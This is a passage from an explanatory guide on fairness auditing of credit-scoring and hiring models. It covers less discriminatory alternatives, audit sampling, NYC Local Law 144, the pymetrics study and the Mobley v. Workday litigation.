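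Deleting both group membership and the variables that stand in for it would not necessarily close the gap. If members of group B have more debt relative to their income, and this predicts default, an accurate model will refuse a larger share of them without inferring anyone's group. The gap also becomes harder to detect if the lender has no group data, not even estimates, because it can't calculate an impact ratio or check calibration within groups.

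### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A better approach is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, another model or rule that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap. The search has a fair chance of success because many different models are about equally accurate (the Rashomon set). In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists, but developers rarely find it by accident. They would therefore place the legal duty to search on the company, before it starts using the model, rather than on a rejected applicant who has no access to the company's data.

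Suppose the lender builds three alternatives to its scorecard. It tests them on people who applied before it adopted its cut-off, because it knows which of them repaid. It sets each one to approve 5,400 of 10,000 people. Each extra default costs $6,000, as in the earlier comparison with boosted trees.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Defaults | Yearly cost compared with the current scorecard |
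|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scorecard | 3,600 (60%) | 1,800 (45%) | 0.75 | 297 | – |
| Without monthly income | 3,480 (58%) | 1,920 (48%) | 0.83 | 303 | $36,000 |
| With rent payment history added | 3,450 (57.5%) | 1,950 (48.8%) | 0.85 | 291 | −$36,000 |
| Trained to equalise approval rates | 3,240 (54%) | 2,160 (54%) | 1.00 | 351 | $324,000 |

The lender found the first two by adding or removing one input at a time, which any analyst can do. For the last, it changed what the training algorithm minimises:

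prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The lender could train models with values of λ between zero and the one in the table, then plot their defaults against their impact ratios to see where defaults start to rise.

Rent history is the easy choice if the lender can get the data for less than $36,000 a year, because it improves both columns. If it can't, the model without monthly income is harder to judge, because its six extra defaults may just be noise. If this model and the current scorecard each approve 300 people whom the other refuses, and about 10% of those people default, the standard error of the difference is about 7 defaults. The 95% interval runs from 8 fewer defaults to 20 more.

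In 2020 the lending platform Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fairness. Relman Colfax found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified alternative models with smaller gaps. But the firm and Upstart couldn't agree on how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still serve the company's needs, and the final report, from 2024, recorded an impasse.

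Before searching for alternatives, the lender should set the maximum cost it will accept, in dollars. For example, it might accept any alternative with an expected cost below $50,000 a year. "No statistically significant loss" would be a poor rule because almost no loss is significant if the test sample is small enough.

Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun offer a more exact search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their method finds the linear model with the smallest gap between groups that stays within hard limits on error rates. It can also certify that no better linear model exists, which trial and error cannot do. On real consumer finance data, they found that ordinary training could produce models with unnecessary gaps. The certificate covers only the data and the family of models searched, so an additive model, or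 one that used the rent records nobody had collected, might still have a smaller gap.

If the lender tries 200 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by luck. The lender should choose the model using one year's applicants and check the gap on the next year's. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), a related paper by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, concludes that no purely numerical definition of such an algorithm works and that the law will need a standard of reasonableness.

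### How far a lender may use group data to close the gap

The most direct fix would be a separate cut-off for group B, or a model that takes the applicant's group as an input. In US lending, both are disparate treatment, even when the aim is to help. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs based on race or sex.

The search above uses group data differently. The lender uses the data to compare models, and the training algorithm for the last model uses it too, but the finished model never receives anyone's group and applies one rule to everybody. Lawyers have generally seen this as much safer. The CFPB's new wording makes it slightly less safe, because the ban on intentional proxies covers advantaging people as well as disadvantaging them. Someone could argue that a lender added rent history as a proxy to favour group B. The lender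 would answer that rent history predicts repayment and counts the same for every applicant, and its change log should contain the evidence. Dropping an input that predicts repayment, purely to change the racial mix of approvals, would be harder to defend.

The 2026 rule also limits special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. According to Greenberg Traurig, programs can still target particular areas or income levels as long as they don't use such characteristics directly.

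### Does a simple model make the gap worse?

A scorecard lets an analyst see which inputs drive a gap between groups, but Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that interpretability and equity can conflict. They call a model simple if it puts people who differ in relevant ways into the same cell, such as a bin or a leaf of a small tree, and gives them all the same score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, every such model can be replaced by a more detailed one that is both more accurate and more favourable to the disadvantaged group.

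The rent example shows how this can happen. Suppose the current scorecard puts 1,500 people in a cell with an average risk of 13% and refuses them all. Of these, 300 have paid their rent reliably and have a risk of only 7%, and 240 of those 300 belong to group B. The scorecard treats them like everyone else in the cell because it doesn't include rent history. When rent history is added, these 300 people get loans in place of 300 riskier applicants, most of whom belong to group A.

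Their second result is more troubling. Take another cell, in which every applicant has a risk of either 7% or 17%:

| | 7% risk | 17% risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 120 | 9% |
| Group B | 120 | 280 | 14% |

A lender that can see which column each applicant is in gains nothing from knowing their group. When simplification leaves the lender with only the cell, it can improve its predictions by using group membership, so it has a reason to stereotype applicants by approving all of group A and refusing all of group B, including group B's 120 safe applicants.

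The theorem shows only that at least one more detailed model is better for the disadvantaged group. In the cell above, the average risk is 11%, so a lender using the simple scorecard refuses everyone in it. A model that separates the columns is more accurate, but using it would mean approving 80% of group A and 30% of group B, which creates a gap that the simple scorecard didn't. The theorem also assumes that the lender knows the true risk of every detailed type of applicant, but real lenders have to estimate it, often from very few past borrowers.

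Evidence from real loans is less encouraging than the theorem. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared traditional and more flexible models on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the flexible models.

A model can be interpretable without being "simple" in this sense. An analyst can read an additive model with smooth curves and a few dozen inputs, even though it gives different scores to almost everyone. The argument is a reason to avoid coarse bins and very short rule lists and to add informative inputs, but it gives the lender no particular reason to switch to boosted trees.

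### Auditing one decision at a time

Group measures can't identify which applicants a biased model harmed. Barach's paper, from August 2026, proposes a tool for hiring systems that tries to. It scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with their protected characteristics set to those of the advantaged group, much like the tests that swap names on CVs. The difference is

Δ = s(x) − s(x₀)

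where x is the candidate's record and x₀ is the altered one. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the tool flags the decision. It needs only two runs of the model per candidate, so an employer could use it on a supplier's system.

Barach tested it on two public datasets, neither of which is about hiring. The main one contains US census records, and Barach used an income above $50,000 as a proxy for advancing to the next stage. A logistic regression trained on this data, with sex, race and age as direct inputs, was severely biased, with an impact ratio for women of 0.078. Changing the protected characteristics altered the decision for 8.0% of the 14,653 test records. For 0.9% of the records, or about 132 people, the change turned a rejection into an acceptance.

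The paper's main result is that ranking decisions by the size of Δ identifies the altered ones with an AUC of 0.963. This is less impressive than it looks because Barach defines an altered decision by the same two scores that give Δ, which nearly guarantees a high AUC. Reviewing the top 5% of ranked decisions finds 55% of the harmed candidates, and finding 80% requires reviewing 34%. An employer would do better to select the 132 cases in which the rejection disappears, and could find all of them by reviewing under 1% of decisions.

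The tool's explanations also need improvement. For one rejected woman, changing the protected characteristics raised the score by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the three factors that the tool lists as responsible add up to only 21.5. These factors come from a linear approximation of the model. According to the paper, such an approximation can describe a non-linear model poorly, so the explanations need the same fidelity tests as SHAP and LIME.

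A more useful finding in the paper is that an earlier version of the tool identified altered decisions worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.265. That version did poorly because it measured bias as the share of a score's attributions that came from protected characteristics and ignored the score's distance from the cut-off. Sex might account for most of the attributions for a candidate who would have failed anyway, but for very little of them in a case where it changed the decision.

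As a test, Barach also reversed every flagged decision. This raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, but it stayed far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between men and women in the data.

This remaining gap is the main obstacle to using the tool on the fictional lender. Its scorecard doesn't take group membership as an input, so changing an applicant's group changes nothing, and Δ is zero for all 10,000 applicants despite the impact ratio of 0.75. To get a nonzero Δ, the lender would have to declare some inputs proxies for group membership. The tool would flag the applicant at 16% as a victim of bias if the lender declared card utilisation a proxy and reset it to group A's average, but it would find no bias if the lender treated utilisation as a legitimate measure of risk.

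## Auditing a system in use

The lender can run most of the checks described so far on itself, but applicants, regulators and courts have little reason to trust the results without an independent audit.

### Before anyone opens a file

The lender and its auditor should first agree on what would count as a failure, because once the results are in, the lender will be tempted to call any problem minor. For the scorecard, they might set four criteria:

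- Every sampled decision replays to the same score and outcome.
- With 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of refusal notices give a wrong reason or leave out a principal one.
- Wherever an impact ratio is below 0.8, the lender has searched for an alternative and can justify its choice.
- Reviewers catch at least 30 of 40 planted errors.

An audit should cover the whole decision system over a fixed period, for example by including every application received in 2027. An audit of the scorecard alone would miss a knockout rule or a careless reviewer. For this reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment. Small gaps can add up across stages. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, it is 0.9³, or 0.73, over the whole process.

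The auditor should have no financial stake in the result, but the lender still pays the fee and can hire someone more lenient next year. A contract can limit this influence. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe an agreement under which pymetrics, a hiring software company, gave them data on millions of job applications and had no right to edit, restrict or veto their research.

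### How much the auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. For a system that decides about people, the decision records are probably the most useful material outside the model. In this table, each row adds to the access in the row above:

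| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Whether changing a name, an age or a card balance changes the result | How real applicants fared; what rules and employees did |
| Decision records too | Whether past decisions replay; whether notices match the scores; each group's selection rate; how often reviewers disagreed | Whether errors in the training data misled the model; whether a fairer model was available |
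| The model and its data too | Which inputs drive the scores; what the model learned from; whether retraining would narrow a gap | Whether applicants' data were true; who was put off applying |

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone can mislead, since auditors cannot try every possible input and their findings depend on which ones they pick. A developer who knows the test cases can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system. It provides that evidence only if the auditor tests the version the company uses.

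The case for white-box access depends on the model. The lender's scorecard fits on a page, so there is no good reason to hide it from an auditor. With a large language model, white-box access lets researchers test edits like the one that reduced hiring bias, but interpretability tools have so far helped little in explaining individual decisions. An auditor with limited time should usually ask for the records first.

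### Choosing the files

Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the year's 4,600 refusals at random and finds no wrong reason in any of them. If the true share of refusals with a wrong reason is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

so the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to about 45 applicants could still have received a wrong reason. A quick approximation for a sample of n files with no errors is 3/n, so 60 files would support a limit of only 5%, and a limit of 0.1% would take 3,000. If the auditor finds a single wrong reason among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6% and the lender fails the criterion.

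The calculation holds only if the 300 files are drawn at random. If the lender chose them, the auditor knows only that at least 300 refusals had correct reasons, and the other 4,300 could all have wrong ones. Tampering with a random sample is less obvious but does similar damage. If 5% of refusals have a wrong reason, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of finding none is about one in five million. But if the lender's staff check the sample first and replace those files with ones that have correct reasons, the auditor will find none.

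A list can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Suppose an employee, not the scorecard, made 200 of the 4,600 refusals, and those files are in a different system that nobody mentioned. The 1% limit then covers only the other 4,400. Up to 44 of those could be errors, and so could all 200 of the missing refusals, so the limit for all refusals is 5.3%.

The auditor should therefore get the full list of applications, compare it with an outside count such as the credit bureau's invoices, and only then draw a random sample. The auditor should also copy the files directly from the log, before anyone can tidy them. Even with a complete list, a random sample of 300 would include only about 13 of the employee's refusals. Finding no errors in 13 files is still consistent with an error rate of about 20%, so these refusals need a separate, larger sample.

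### Working through the evidence

The auditor replays each sampled decision from its stored inputs and versions, preferably on a computer the lender doesn't control. The sample for this step should include both approvals and refusals.

To check the reasons, the auditor starts from the notice the applicant received, because a faulty template could have printed the wrong reasons even if the lender's log holds the right ones. For the scorecard, the auditor recalculates each applicant's shortfalls. For boosted trees, the auditor has to repeat the fidelity tests, since matching the notice to a SHAP value proves little if the SHAP value is wrong.

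Group results should come from the individual records and not from the lender's summary. Some applicants won't have stated their race or sex, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how to calculate the difference they could make. If a group has a known applicants, s of them selected, and x applicants' groups are unknown, its true selection rate lies between

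s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants (90 of 200). The impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 30% (90 of 300) and the ratio 0.60. If they were all Black and the tool recommended them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme, but a report that gives only the 0.90 doesn't show how much the missing data could change the ratio.

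The auditor can test human review by planting the 40 errors and comparing the results with the logged reading times and overrides. Interviews also help, because a reviewer who can't name a case in which they would overrule the score probably never overrules it.

The audit report should state which version the auditor tested, how the auditor chose the files, what the lender withheld and which criteria the system failed. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know the auditor's access and methods to interpret an audit properly. Each failure then needs a deadline and a person responsible for fixing it. If six of the 300 notices were wrong, the lender should correct those six and repair the system, and the auditor should then draw a new sample from decisions made after the repair.

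### What happened in New York

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year and notify candidates. Employers must also publish the impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance*. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't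 apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues calculate at no more than $547,500 a year. An audit contract should therefore settle, before anyone knows the results, who will receive the report.

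Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants this affected, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if those applicants resembled the others.

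The law permits invented test data when an employer has too little of its own, and some auditors generated the scores at random. Random scores will show nearly equal results for every group, whatever the tool does. Some employers also erased each previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits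 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, expect the changes to make enforcement more consistent. That may be optimistic, since the city declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

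### How a tool can pass while its results differ by job

Local Law 144 also lets auditors pool data from several jobs and employers, which can hide large differences. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, explains the problem in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. In numbers, it might look like this:

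| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, against A |
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67, against B |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The result would be the same if the table showed two employers instead of two jobs. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of each group and another accepts 40% of each. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 in group B apply for the second, and the remaining 200 in each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 72% for group A and 48% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

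Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling the data hid real differences. Pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, then recommended some of them to employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. With all applications pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8.

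The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met this test. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers corrected for this, which left 82 positions, or 10.6%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

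Relying on one supplier also increased the share of applicants who were recommended for none of the positions they applied for. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An audit of one employer can't detect this.

The study doesn't show that pymetrics or its customers broke the law. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the jobs well, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model existed. They knew the race of only about 40% of applicants. Software that reads CVs may also give different results from games. But the case for testing each position is strong, because US guidelines already assess adverse impact job by job. Where a job has too few applicants for a useful test, the auditor could combine similar jobs that use the same model and cut-off, and say so.

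### Workday and the European regulators

Courts may eventually examine hiring software more closely than New York's auditors have. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, job applicants claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead, along with a claim that Workday's software can use gaps in employment as a sign of disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but the judge held that a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in screening (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's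 Motion*, 2026). Bana told Dunham that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm", but after this ruling the supplier may be exposed as well.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which it said could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The court will hear the motion to break up the group on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminates.

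The dispute shows why an employer should log which features were on for each application and what they returned. Without these records, neither side can easily show whether software scored a given person. Employers may have to produce them even though they aren't defendants. In January, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticised the applicants' lawyers for not subpoenaing any third parties, although they had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026).

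The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. In these actions, national authorities examine the same subject and compare their findings. Employers in Europe should have their explanations and records of human review ready before authorities ask for them.

### Watching the system between audits

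An annual audit could miss a problem that starts the week after it ends, so the lender also has to monitor the system itself. The first thing to watch is who applies. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each bin with the share at launch:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that at launch 47% of applicants used under 30% of their card limits, 35% used 30–80% and 18% used more. A year later the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.034, and lenders commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But nobody who uses more than 80% of their limits can pass this scorecard, so the shift could add up to 700 refusals per 10,000 applicants. The lender should also track refusal rates, overall and for each group.

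Performance takes longer to measure because defaults take time to occur. If the lender makes 1,350 loans in a quarter and expects 5.5% to default, that is about 74 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 8. More than 91 defaults would be a reason to investigate. Missed first payments can give an earlier warning.

Tracking the reasons given on refusal notices can reveal faults within days. If missed payments are cited on 20% of notices one week and 45% the next, the credit bureau has probably changed its file format. A sudden change in how often reviewers override the system is also worth investigating, especially if it comes from one reviewer.

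With 20 such measures and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the lender should expect about one false alarm every time it checks. An alarm should therefore lead to an internal investigation first, and to an audit only if the lender can't explain it. Other changes call for new audit work straight away:

| Change | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| A retrained model or a new input | The whole audit |
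| A new cut-off or business rule | Replays, stated reasons and group results |
| New explanation software or a new baseline | Tests of the stated reasons |
| A new product, region or type of applicant | Accuracy, calibration and group results |
| A supplier's update to a language model | Repeated runs, edited test files and group results |
| More automation, or less time for reviewers | Checks of human review |

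### When the supplier won't reveal the model

Many companies buy their models, and a supplier may refuse to show how they work. The buyer is still responsible for its decisions. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The buyer can still learn a good deal by submitting edited test files, comparing scores with later outcomes and calculating group results from its own records. But a US lender shouldn't refuse credit based on a supplier's score that comes without reasons.

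The buyer has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for fixed versions, notice of changes, a test copy of the exact version in use, and the main factors behind each score, with their baseline. If the supplier offers an existing audit, the buyer should ask which jobs, employers and settings the data came from, and insist on separate results for its own applicants.

The contract should also let an independent auditor examine the model in confidence. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do this while the model stays under the supplier's control. The auditor can send tests to run on the supplier's servers, or work in a secure room at the supplier's offices. Confidentiality clauses like those in financial auditing add legal protection. The buyer also needs the supplier's help with complaints and investigations, and a right to end the contract without penalty if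 an audit finds a serious fault that the supplier won't fix.

If the supplier refuses all of this, an employer could still use the tool to decide the order in which recruiters read applications, provided they read every one.
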